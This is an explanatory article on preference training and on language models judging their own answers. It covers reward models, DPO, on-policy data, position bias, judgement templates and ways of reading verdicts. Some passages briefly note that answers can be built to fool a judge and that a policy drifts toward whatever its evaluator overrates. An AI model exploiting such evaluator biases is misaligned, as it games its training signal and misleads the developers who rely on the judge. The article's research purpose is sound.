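# Pairwise judgement as an instruction: using a language model to judge its own answers

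## Preferences, reward models and judges

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant partly by training it on comparisons, each consisting of two answers to the same request with the better one marked. At first, people made these comparisons. Developers later trained a second model to imitate people's choices, and more recently they have prompted ordinary language models with a written instruction to compare the answers. A language model used this way is called a judge. If it is the same model that wrote the answers, or a copy of it, it is called a self-judge, and the model is trained on its own judgements of its own answers.

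Suppose someone asks what to do about the basil that keeps wilting on their kitchen windowsill. Answer A tells them to push a finger into the soil, water only when the top is dry, and check that the pot drains. Answer B spends five paragraphs on light, humidity and the history of the herb, and recommends watering every day. A person reads both and picks A. The record of that choice contains the request, the winner and the loser, but not how much better A was or why. Preference training uses many thousands of such records to change a model's weights.

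### The three stages

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before preference training. A developer collects requests with good answers and trains the network to predict each token of the answer from everything before it. The network was already trained to predict tokens on web text, but the loss now counts only the answer's tokens. After SFT, the model answers a question instead of continuing the text. If answer A is preferred to answer B, SFT on A makes A's wording more likely but doesn't use B, because SFT only trains the model to imitate good answers. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training works on whole answers, while SFT works token by token, and that preference training also provides negative feedback.

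Most later work builds on the three-stage recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to make OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In the first stage, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using roughly 13,000 prompts. In the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt for about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. In the third, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO adjusted the policy (the model that writes the answers) so that its answers scored higher. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

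A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number, the score *r* of an answer to a request. People supply choices and no scores, so the second stage needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

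Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores basil answer A 2.0 and basil answer B 1.0, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. With the scores above, that loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

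Ouyang and colleagues found that their contract labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. A reward model therefore matched a labeller about as well as a second labeller would have. It still mispredicted more than a quarter of the comparisons, partly because people disagree about which answer is better.

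The third stage then looks for a policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where *x* is a request and *y* an answer sampled from the policy. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty, of strength β, on the distance between the policy and a reference model, a fixed copy of the policy as it stood when this stage began. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions lie. Without the penalty the policy could wander off into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where a high score is no evidence of quality, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

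### Training on the order alone

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model. Their starting point is that the objective above has a known best solution: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that everything sums to one. Read backwards, this equation expresses the score in terms of the policy. The score of an answer equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a quantity that depends on the request alone. That last quantity is very hard to compute. But Bradley-Terry only ever uses the difference between two scores for the same request, so it cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

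$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. The first logarithm measures how far the policy has raised the probability of the winner since training began, and the second does the same for the loser. Their difference, scaled by β, replaces the score gap in Bradley-Terry. With a small β, the policy has to move a long way from the reference model before the loss on that pair becomes small. The outer −log σ is the same penalty as in reward modelling, and training averages it over all pairs.

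Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, which corresponds to a 50% preference for each answer. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of answer A by 5 and lowers that of B by 5, the gap becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1, the implied preference for A rises to 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the other down, with a weight that depends on how wrong the policy's implied order still is. The weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 when the gap reaches 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

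The DPO loss rewards only the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. Lambert notes that the lost probability may go to text that resembles neither. DPO also treats slight and overwhelming preferences alike. This is convenient when a language model supplies the preferences, because the loss needs only the judge's choice of "A" or "B". In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) also tried using the judge's probability for its chosen letter as a score in reinforcement learning. The resulting policy was worse than one trained with a conventional reward model.

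### Who wrote the answers

Data are on-policy when the current policy wrote the answers, and off-policy when another model or an older version of the policy did. Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons collected before the run, while online training collects new ones during it. Usage varies between papers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) classes ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset as off-policy, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) accepts answers from a recent saved copy of the policy as on-policy, and Lee and colleagues apply "off-policy" to methods that sample a large batch from the policy, label it and only then train. The detail to check in any paper is how many times the policy is updated between writing an answer and training on it.

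Fresh answers are useful because they contain the mistakes the current policy makes. If the policy would never recommend watering the basil daily, a pair that penalises this advice does little to correct those mistakes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that on-policy DPO with large enough batches has an exponential advantage over any learner restricted to answers from the starting policy. The advantage looks smaller in practice. Lambert, surveying comparisons of DPO with online reinforcement learning, puts DPO "a hair behind". The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, did well with pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected answer. Their theory was that the contrast between the two answers matters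 more than which model wrote them.

Training on fresh answers can even give worse results than training on a fixed set. *CroCo* (2026) compares offline and online DPO, using an external reward model to score the answers for both. The offline run climbed about 0.6 above the baseline within 200 steps and stayed there, while the online run stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. The paper attributes the difference to a feedback loop in which the reward model keeps scoring the policy's new answers and the policy drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates. That explanation is plausible, although a single comparison cannot establish it. The result does suggest that the usefulness of on-policy data is limited by how accurately the evaluator judges answers it has not seen before.

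They also need an evaluator during training, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* points out that frequently consulting a human annotator or a reward model can raise the cost considerably. As a compromise, it generates one batch of answers from the policy before training starts or resumes.

### Comparing two answers or marking one

Unlike a reward model, a judge gives its assessment in generated text, and a prompt can ask for that assessment in two ways. In pairwise judgement, the prompt contains two answers and asks which is better, and the judge often replies with the single token A or B. In single-answer judgement, also called pointwise, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a mark. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses single-answer judgement. Its prompt tells the judge to award up to five points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and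 clarity, and the answers with the highest and lowest marks form the training pair. Marks on such a short scale bunch together. The team saw many 4s while preparing examples for the judge. They averaged three sampled marks for each answer and discarded any pair that still tied.

A judge's scores for individual answers often disagree with its pairwise choices. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, warn that a judge can give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them side by side. Pairwise choices can also be circular, with the judge preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

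Marking answers individually takes fewer judgements than comparing them in pairs. Four answers need four marks but six comparisons, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Using both orders guards against position bias, the tendency to choose an answer because of its place in the prompt. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews literature in which pairwise verdicts agree better with people's, because each answer gives the judge something to measure the other against. That literature also finds pairwise verdicts more biased towards surface traits such as length and tone. Answers designed to fool the judge are more likely to succeed when it marks them individually.

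### Why let the policy judge

A separate reward model takes up memory. Lee and colleagues measure memory in units of *p*, the number of parameters in the base model. DPO holds 2*p* (policy and reference model), and the three-stage recipe holds 3*p*. Their own self-judging method also holds 2*p*, because the frozen reference model doubles as the judge. For their 7-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, 2*p* is 28 gigabytes of weights and 3*p* is 42. Lambert also counts a fourth model for PPO, a value function that estimates how much reward is still to come at each token. Removing the reward model saves a full *p* only if it is as large as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which is less than 4% of the policy's size.

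A reward model also needs its own training stage and data, and that training can go wrong. In the InstructGPT work, reward models overfitted in a single pass over the data when the team shuffled the comparisons from each prompt into the dataset as if they were independent. Training reward models with the full 175 billion parameters could also be unstable.

Yuan and colleagues are more concerned about a third drawback. Developers freeze the reward model once it is trained, so the policy keeps changing while its evaluator does not. The quality of the original human comparisons limits how well the reward model can guide the policy, and the reward model becomes outdated because it was trained on answers from earlier policies. If judging is one more instruction that a language model can follow, a single model can both answer and judge, and training it to answer may improve its judging. Yuan and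 colleagues hoped for this but expected the effect to level off.

The danger of training on an evaluator's judgements is that its errors become targets. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries and found that, with a simple prompt, it favoured longer, more repetitive ones than people did. People preferred the DPO summaries to those of a PPO model 58% of the time, but GPT-4 with that prompt chose them only 47% of the time, which reversed the result. Because GPT-4 was used only for evaluation, the team could correct the misleading figure by checking it against human judgements and rewording the prompt. If the same verdicts had been used as training labels, the policy would have learned to write longer, more repetitive summaries, and the judge would have scored them as improvements.

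The DPO weighting makes this worse for individual mistakes. If a policy already favours the better basil answer by a gap of 1, a correct label on that pair has a weight of 0.27, while a wrong label has a weight of 0.73, nearly three times as much, because the loss treats the policy's correct ordering as the error. Random mistakes partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias toward length or a confident tone pushes the policy the same way every time. A separate reward model has such biases too, but its errors need not match the policy's. A self-judge has the same parameters as the policy, or started from them, so the same error about watering basil can produce a bad answer and then lead the judge to approve it.

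## Why a comparison can be treated as an instruction

A self-judge can replace a reward model only if the policy is able to compare answers. The argument that it should be able to has three steps:

1. A developer can write any comparison of two answers as a prompt that has a short correct reply.
2. Models trained on many tasks written as prompts also get better at other tasks written as prompts.
3. A model that answers requests can therefore learn to compare answers, and improve at it, as it would with any other task.

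In the basil example, the prompt contains the question about the wilting plant, answer A, answer B and the words "Which answer is better, A or B?" Developers call the fixed wording around the question and the answers a judgement template. The correct reply is the letter A, because the person chose that answer. Training on this example is ordinary SFT, which makes the letter A more likely as the next token.

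The mathematics is close to that of a reward model. Before producing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Counting only the letters A and B, with logits $z_A$ and $z_B$, the probability of A is

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \sigma(z_A - z_B)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with logits in place of scores, and the loss is the same. But a reward model scores each answer separately, while both of the judge's logits depend on the whole prompt, which contains both answers. The judge can therefore compare the answers directly. It can also show position bias, or prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, neither of which is possible when each answer has a fixed score.

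The weaker claim behind treating a comparison as an instruction is that a language model can read a comparison, reply with a letter and learn from labelled examples. If this holds, a developer who has enough labelled comparisons can do without a reward model. The stronger claim is that practice at either answering or judging makes a model better at the other. The hope that a model can keep improving by training on its own verdicts depends on this stronger claim, because the judge has to improve as the policy does.

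The weak claim holds even for models not trained to follow instructions. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) showed pairs of very short stories to two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and measured the probabilities they gave to the answers A and B. In one test, each pair was a story and a copy with its words in random order. Asked which was better, the two base models, trained only to continue text, preferred the intact story in 100% and 97% of 60 pairs. They were far worse at picking the story that answered the writing prompt when the other was an intact story written for a different prompt. Accuracy on that test stayed between 50% and 70% for every model at every stage of training.

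### How the idea developed

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic used comparisons of this kind in a method called Constitutional AI. They gave a language model a request, two answers and a written principle, then asked a multiple-choice question about which answer fitted the principle better. They trained a separate reward model on these choices and kept it fixed while they used it to train the policy. In 2023, the MT-Bench benchmark used GPT-4 to judge other models' answers to 80 two-turn questions, and the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" became common. Several training methods of the time also used a language model to choose between two answers, but Lee and colleagues point out that these methods kept the evaluator separate from the policy.

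Lee and colleagues argued in 2024 that choosing the better of two answers is a special case of instruction following, and their method, SELF-JUDGE, trains a single model both to answer and to judge. Yuan and colleagues made a similar argument the same year, but about judging single answers. They hoped that learning to answer would improve judging, as in multitask training, where a model that learns many tasks at once transfers skill between them. Both papers contain results that test this stronger claim.

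### Does practice at answering improve the judge?

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in several ways on HH-Helpful, a dataset of people's choices between two answers, and measured how often each version's judgements matched choices left out of its training data. They also had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training | Agreement with people | Wins for its own answers |
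|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 66.11% | n/a |
| Judge, comparisons only | 66.49% | n/a |
| Judge, plus writing the preferred answers | 68.32% | 5.78% |
| Judge, plus further answers from another part of the dataset | 67.84% | 20.26% |

The judge trained on comparisons alone did about as well as the reward model, as the weak claim predicts. Adding answer-writing to the training gave a 1.83-point gain, which is the evidence for carry-over. However, the added answers were the winners of the same comparisons, so the gain could come from learning more about what these particular people preferred, without any general link between answering and judging. The last row is harder to reconcile with the strong claim. The further answers more than tripled the model's win rate, but its accuracy as a judge fell by 0.48 points. Lee and colleagues suspect that these answers, which came from a model already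 trained on human preferences, differed too much from those in the comparisons.

The gains may also be too small to distinguish from chance. The paper reports 43,835 training comparisons but not the size of the test split. If the two judges' mistakes were independent, a 1.83-point gap would need about 5,000 test comparisons to reach the usual 95% threshold. With 2,200 test comparisons, a twentieth the size of the training set, the standard error of the gap would be 1.4 points. The judges saw the same comparisons, so their mistakes overlap and the real standard error is smaller. If exactly one judge was right on a fifth of those 2,200 comparisons, the standard error would be about 1 point and the gain would be borderline. The 0.38-point lead over the reward model and the 0.48-point fall would both be well within the error. The paper also reports only one figure for each version, so readers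 can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

Yuan and colleagues report larger gains with Llama 2 70B. They measure how often the judge's scores put two answers in the same order as human rankings do. After SFT on ordinary answers, with no judging examples, the model ordered 65.1% of pairs correctly. It therefore had some judging ability without practice, although the experiment does not show whether that ability came from instruction tuning or was already in the base model. Adding 1,630 judging examples raised accuracy to 78.7%, the largest gain in either paper. Because this gain came from practice at judging, it shows that judging can be trained, but not that training on answers improves it.

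The later rounds are a better test of carry-over because the team added no new judging examples. They used DPO to train the model on pairs of its own answers, ordered by its own marks. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after the next. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became a better judge because it got better at following instructions generally. The result also fits a narrower explanation, that training on averaged marks made the model apply its existing preferences more consistently.

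These gains, too, are close to the sampling error. The test set has 541 examples, and each request has 2.85 ranked answers on average, which gives roughly 1,400 pairs if an example is a request, or 500 if it is a single answer. If the rounds are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.5 points with 1,400 pairs and 2.5 points with 500. Neither round's gain is clearly distinguishable from chance, and the combined 3-point rise is between 1.2 and 2 standard errors. Other measures give some support. The rank correlation with people's orderings rose in both rounds, from 0.279 to 0.331 and then 0.349. But the share of perfect-scoring answers that people had also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3% and then fell to 43.2%.

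The 65.1% accuracy depends heavily on the prompt, which awards up to five points for separate qualities. Yuan and colleagues also tested a prompt from earlier work that uses a five-point scale but describes each level of quality as a multiple-choice option. With that prompt, the same model's accuracy was 26.6%. Guessing which of two answers is better would give 50%, so a lack of knowledge alone cannot explain the lower score. Tied or unusable marks probably counted as errors. Such a test measures the model and the prompt together, so a poor score may reflect the prompt's wording more than the model's ability to compare answers.

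Training can make a judge less sensitive to the wording of its prompt. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on reworded templates. Its accuracy barely changed across one English and two Chinese prompts.

### Does practice at judging improve the answers?

The evidence that learning to judge improves a model's answers is weaker. When Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained on answers and judging examples with one trained on answers alone, GPT-4 preferred the former on 30.5% of test prompts and the latter on 30.9%, with the rest tied, so learning to judge neither improved nor harmed the answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the win rate fell from 67.4% to 59.3% when they greatly increased the number of judging examples by asking about separate principles such as honesty, although adding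 written rationales recovered most of the loss.

Yu and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on about 40,000 examples, four-fifths of which were judging tasks. The model averaged 83.4 on seven tests of general ability, against 83.1 for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which had much more training. They conclude that analysing answers step by step improves problem-solving in general. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because they didn't compare the model with the base model or with one trained only on the non-judging fifth of the data. The base model may already have had most of the knowledge that these tests measure. GPT-4o also wrote many of the judging examples, so some of the benefit could come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

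### Solving a problem and still misjudging it

If skill at answering carried over fully to judging, a model that can solve a problem would also recognise a correct solution. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *S2J*, using questions with known answers from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each of twelve models first tried to solve the problems and then, in a separate task, picked the better of two responses to each problem, one correct and one incorrect. The team measured how often a model picked the wrong response on problems it had solved, and called this rate the solve-to-judge gap.

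The gap ranges from 14.9% to 35.2% across models in the paper's main text, but from 13.9% to 37.3% in its detailed results. The table shows results for five of the twelve models, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Solved | Judged correctly | Judged correctly when given the answer | Misjudged, of those solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3% | 60.0% | 82.6% | 37.3% |
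| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64.5% | 66.7% | 94.5% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 79.4% | 94.4% | 16.0% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B (trained as a judge) | 80.8% | 81.6% | 96.5% | 13.9% |

A gap of 37.3% is a poor result, since a model that guessed at random would misjudge half of the problems it had solved. One of the paper's examples shows how a model can misjudge a problem it has solved. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this problem correctly. As a judge, it praised a response that halved the 4 and arrived at (2, 2), and it criticised the response that found (8, 2).

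The published figures also show that solving a problem did little to help this model judge it. On MATH, its judgements were correct for 66.3% of the problems it had solved and 66.8% of all problems, so its accuracy on the problems it had failed to solve must have been about 68%. On MMLU-Pro, the same arithmetic gives 66% for solved problems and 57% for unsolved ones, so solving made some difference there. GPQA probably exaggerates the gap. This model answered 32% of the four-option questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, so many of its "solved" problems were lucky guesses.

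When Sun and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, judging became much more accurate, because the judge only had to check which response ended with that answer instead of solving the problem. The 32-billion-parameter models reached 92.6% to 96.5% and the 7-billion-parameter models 82.6% to 91.5%, so the paper's description of the models as converging on about 95% fits only the larger ones. The smaller ones still made a fair number of mistakes on what was largely a matching task.

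Sun and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to solve problems limits its ability to judge answers. Their results suggest that the model also has to use that ability while judging. A model that reaches the right answer when asked to solve a problem may not work through the same problem when shown two finished responses. They therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its own solution before giving a verdict, with one reward for a good solution and another for a correct verdict. On a broader set of questions with known answers, the untrained model judged 56.7% correctly. Rewarding only the verdict raised this to 62.5%, and rewarding both raised it to 65.5%. Rewarding only the solution lowered it to 53.4%. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, practice at answering seemed to help when the model was also learning to judge.

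### Are better models better judges?

The solve-to-judge gap concerns one model in two roles, but different models can also be compared to see whether those that write better answers are also better judges. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models in two ways: by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a baseline's, and by how closely their verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. The measure of agreement was kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The correlation between the rankings was 0.84 on one set of requests and 0.97 on another, where 1 means an identical order.

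These figures cover only the easier comparisons, because the team discarded the cases, more than half of the total, in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With those cases included, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79. They were generally lower still when weaker models served as the reference. Using GPT-4o for both rankings may also inflate the agreement, since a model with preferences similar to GPT-4o's would do well on both. Two rankings can also match perfectly while every model on them misjudges a third of the problems it can solve, because a ranking shows only the models' order. Liu and colleagues note that self-improvement would look feasible if the relationship also held as a single model is trained, which their experiment does not test.

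Work from 2026 fits this argument less neatly. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compares models' general abilities with their accuracy at judging whether answers are safe, and finds no ability that predicts it consistently. Instruction following, which should matter most if the argument is right, did not correlate significantly with judging in any of the tasks. Some models that behaved safely were bad at judging safety, and some that behaved unsafely were good at it. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests judges on eight benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model came within 1.74 points of the best 14-billion-parameter one. *FairJudge* (2026) finds that general models with 72 and 671 billion parameters are not uniformly better judges, and that much smaller models benefit from being trained to judge. Size is only a rough guide to how well a model answers, but these results suggest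 that training in judging can matter more than general ability.

Judging and answering can nevertheless improve during the same run. *J-Zero* (2026) adapts a judge alongside the model that solves the tasks, and the judge's accuracy on a standard test rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Because the judge was also being adapted, the gain can't be credited to better answering. By contrast, Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training made both model families write noticeably more predictable stories but hardly increased their preference for such stories when judging. The estimated shift was under one percentage point, although the data can't rule out about five points on the pairs that differed most. A developer therefore has to measure the judge separately, even when the policy is clearly improving.

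### What the word "better" leaves open

A model can follow the instruction to choose without applying the standard the developer had in mind. Nik Khah and Bahreini found an example when they changed one word in their prompt to ask which story was "more creative". The base models still preferred the intact story to its scrambled copy, in 95% and 88% of pairs, but every trained model failed the test. After SFT, Zephyr chose the scrambled copy in 87% of pairs, even though it followed the format almost perfectly, with 99% of its probability on the letters A and B. When asked which story was "better", it chose the intact one in 88% of pairs. The researchers think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual".

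Asking which answer is "better" may not work where people's tastes differ, even though it worked here. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models on people's preferences between pieces of creative writing. The models agreed with people 53.9% of the time on average, and their reasoning ability barely correlated with their accuracy (0.08). Better reasoning helps a judge find an arithmetic mistake, but the less popular of two poems may not contain a mistake.

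The argument's first step also assumes that every comparison has a correct reply. For a mathematics problem, it usually does. For most requests, "correct" means whatever the person who labelled the pair chose, and people often disagree, as the InstructGPT labellers did. Someone who wants to save their basil will choose the short answer about checking the soil, while someone who enjoys reading about herbs might choose the five paragraphs. If the template's only question is which answer is better, the judge receives the same prompt in both cases and cannot give both people the verdict they would have chosen.

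## Asking for a verdict and reading it

To get a verdict, a developer has to write the prompt, decide which answer goes first and turn the judge's output into a choice. Each of these steps can change the result. For the basil question, a completed judgement template could look like this:

> Here are a request and two answers to it.
>
> Request: The basil on my kitchen windowsill keeps wilting. What should I do?
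>
> Answer A: Push a finger into the soil and water only when the top is dry. Check that the pot drains.
>
> Answer B: Basil is an ancient herb that loves light and humidity. Water it every day.
>
> Choose the answer that is more likely to save the plant. Ignore length and order.
>
> Reply with one letter, A or B.

The request and the answers change with every comparison. In this example, the criterion is whether the advice is likely to save the plant. The last line sets the reply format so that a program can find the verdict without interpreting prose.

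Criteria can be broad or narrow. The template in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* lists seven qualities, from helpfulness to ethicality, and includes an instruction to ignore the answers' order and length. This instruction did not reliably prevent position bias, as the judges still changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places. When Lee and colleagues asked about each principle separately, the judge could prefer one answer for its honesty and the other for its helpfulness. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses different criteria for three kinds of request. For code, the judge should check whether the program works, and for safety, it should look for both harmful help and needless refusals.

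Even rewording a template can change the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. Yagubyan wrote a second template with the same meaning for ten of the pairs, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of pair and model. The second template added step-by-step instructions, so more than the wording differed. Each majority came from only 20 trials, and some close cases might have changed without a new template.

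A template can also include a reference answer. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave judges a human-written answer alongside the two they had to compare. GPT-4's agreement with human annotators rose from 59.4% to 62.6%, and that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 66.2% to 67.9%. The smallest judge's agreement fell from 58.7% to 56.8%. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on questions about a supplied text but lost 3.2 on open questions, where a good answer may be very different from the reference.

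### Reading the verdict

The simplest method is to read the letter that the judge writes. The developer also needs a rule for replies that contain no usable letter. *Judgment Distribution* counts these as ties. When the researchers ran a model themselves, they could also write the opening words of its reply, so that the next token had to be the judgement.

A second method is to read the probabilities the model gives to the tokens A and B before it writes either. If A has 0.60, B has 0.30 and other tokens share the remaining 0.10, A's share of the two letters' probability is 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67. The developer should check how much probability the two letters have together, because the ratio between two very unlikely tokens is weak evidence about the answers. Some tokenisers also treat "A" with and without a leading space as different tokens. Commercial services may return only the most probable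 tokens, and OpenAI's limit is 20.

For a single prompt, both methods pick the same winner if the judge always writes its most probable letter. The probabilities are useful when the developer combines several readings, because a 0.95 can count for more than a 0.55. But a judge that gives A a probability of 0.67 may be right more or less often than 67% of the time, which the developer can check against known answers.

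A third method is to ask the same question several times and average the verdicts. This requires some randomness in the judge's output, which developers control with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model takes the most probable token every time, while at one it samples tokens according to their probabilities. Yagubyan collected 50 verdicts per pair from each judge at a temperature of one, and on average 13.6% went against the judge's most common verdict for that pair. For one pair, the most common of the three possible outcomes (A, B or tie) made up 44% of the verdicts. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so these disagreements reflect both sampling noise and position bias.

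At a temperature of zero, the disagreement rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreements to small numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers run the models. Position bias could also explain some of them if the order of the answers still varied between trials.

A single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases. Raising that to 90% took about three votes, and raising it to 95% took 11. If every pair had been equally unstable, three votes would have reached about 95%, but most of the disagreement came from about half of the pairs. A developer can therefore save money by collecting three votes on every pair and more only where those votes disagree. This makes verdicts more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, since a judge can make the same mistake in every vote.

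### Asking in both orders

To deal with position bias, a developer can ask about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y, and gives X a probability of 0.80 when X comes first and 0.45 when X comes second. If the developer looks only at which answer the judge picks, the first answer wins both times, so the result is a tie under a rule that requires the same winner in both orders. If the developer averages the probabilities instead, X gets 0.625 and wins.

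Log-odds show how much of this verdict comes from position. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), which is zero at 0.50. If *q* is the judge's preference for X regardless of position and *b* is its preference for whichever answer comes first, then

$$q + b = \log\frac{0.80}{0.20} = 1.39, \qquad q - b = \log\frac{0.45}{0.55} = -0.20$$

Adding the equations and halving gives *q* = 0.59, and subtracting them and halving gives *b* = 0.79. Position has a larger effect than quality here, so the winner changes with the order. "Quality" means everything about X, apart from its position, that affects the verdict, possibly including its length. Two readings always fit two unknowns exactly, so one pair can't show whether the judge consistently favours the first answer. A developer has to average *b* over many pairs to find out.

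With two orders, averaging the log-odds would pick the same winner as averaging the probabilities, because both methods choose X whenever its two probabilities add up to more than 1.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared these ways of combining the two orders on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs with a known better answer. Ties earn half a point. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four judges from 2024. The first figure in each cell is for judging with a short explanation before the verdict, and the second is for judging without one. The last column is for judges that marked each answer separately from 1 to 9, with the possible marks averaged according to the probabilities the judge gave them.

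| Judge | Letters from both orders | Probabilities averaged over both orders | Separate marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4 / 89.7 | 88.6 / 90.5 | 87.4 / 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 / 58.9 | 74.2 / 68.6 | 72.7 / 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3 / 53.8 | 63.9 / 59.1 | 63.8 / 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B (trained as a judge) | 59.6 / 48.2 | 69.7 / 48.8 | 64.6 / 75.2 |

Averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner helped every judge, and usually helped the small ones most. When the letters disagree, the better answer often still has the higher average probability, as in the constructed example. Using the average instead of the most probable reply gave higher accuracy in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, prompt formats and tests.

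Asking in both orders doubles the number of model calls. An alternative is to ask once and choose the order at random. Neither answer then benefits systematically from its position, but position can still make individual verdicts wrong. In training data, this turns position bias into random label errors, which partly cancel out.

### When to allow ties

Two answers can be equally good, but a template that offers only A and B makes the judge choose one. A weak judge may handle a third option badly, though. Letting Llama-3.1-8B also reply "tie" lowered its accuracy from 68.9% to 56.7% when verdicts were read from letters, but only from 74.2% to 73.2% when they were read from averaged probabilities. With averaged probabilities, a five-point scale from "much better" to "much worse" lowered accuracy further, to 70.0%. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed with the number of options.

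People seldom call a tie when they have the option. Lyu and colleagues' annotators did so in 4.9% of judgements. Judges can also differ in how readily they call ties. Yagubyan's two judges disagreed on seven of 29 pairs, and in three of those GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner.

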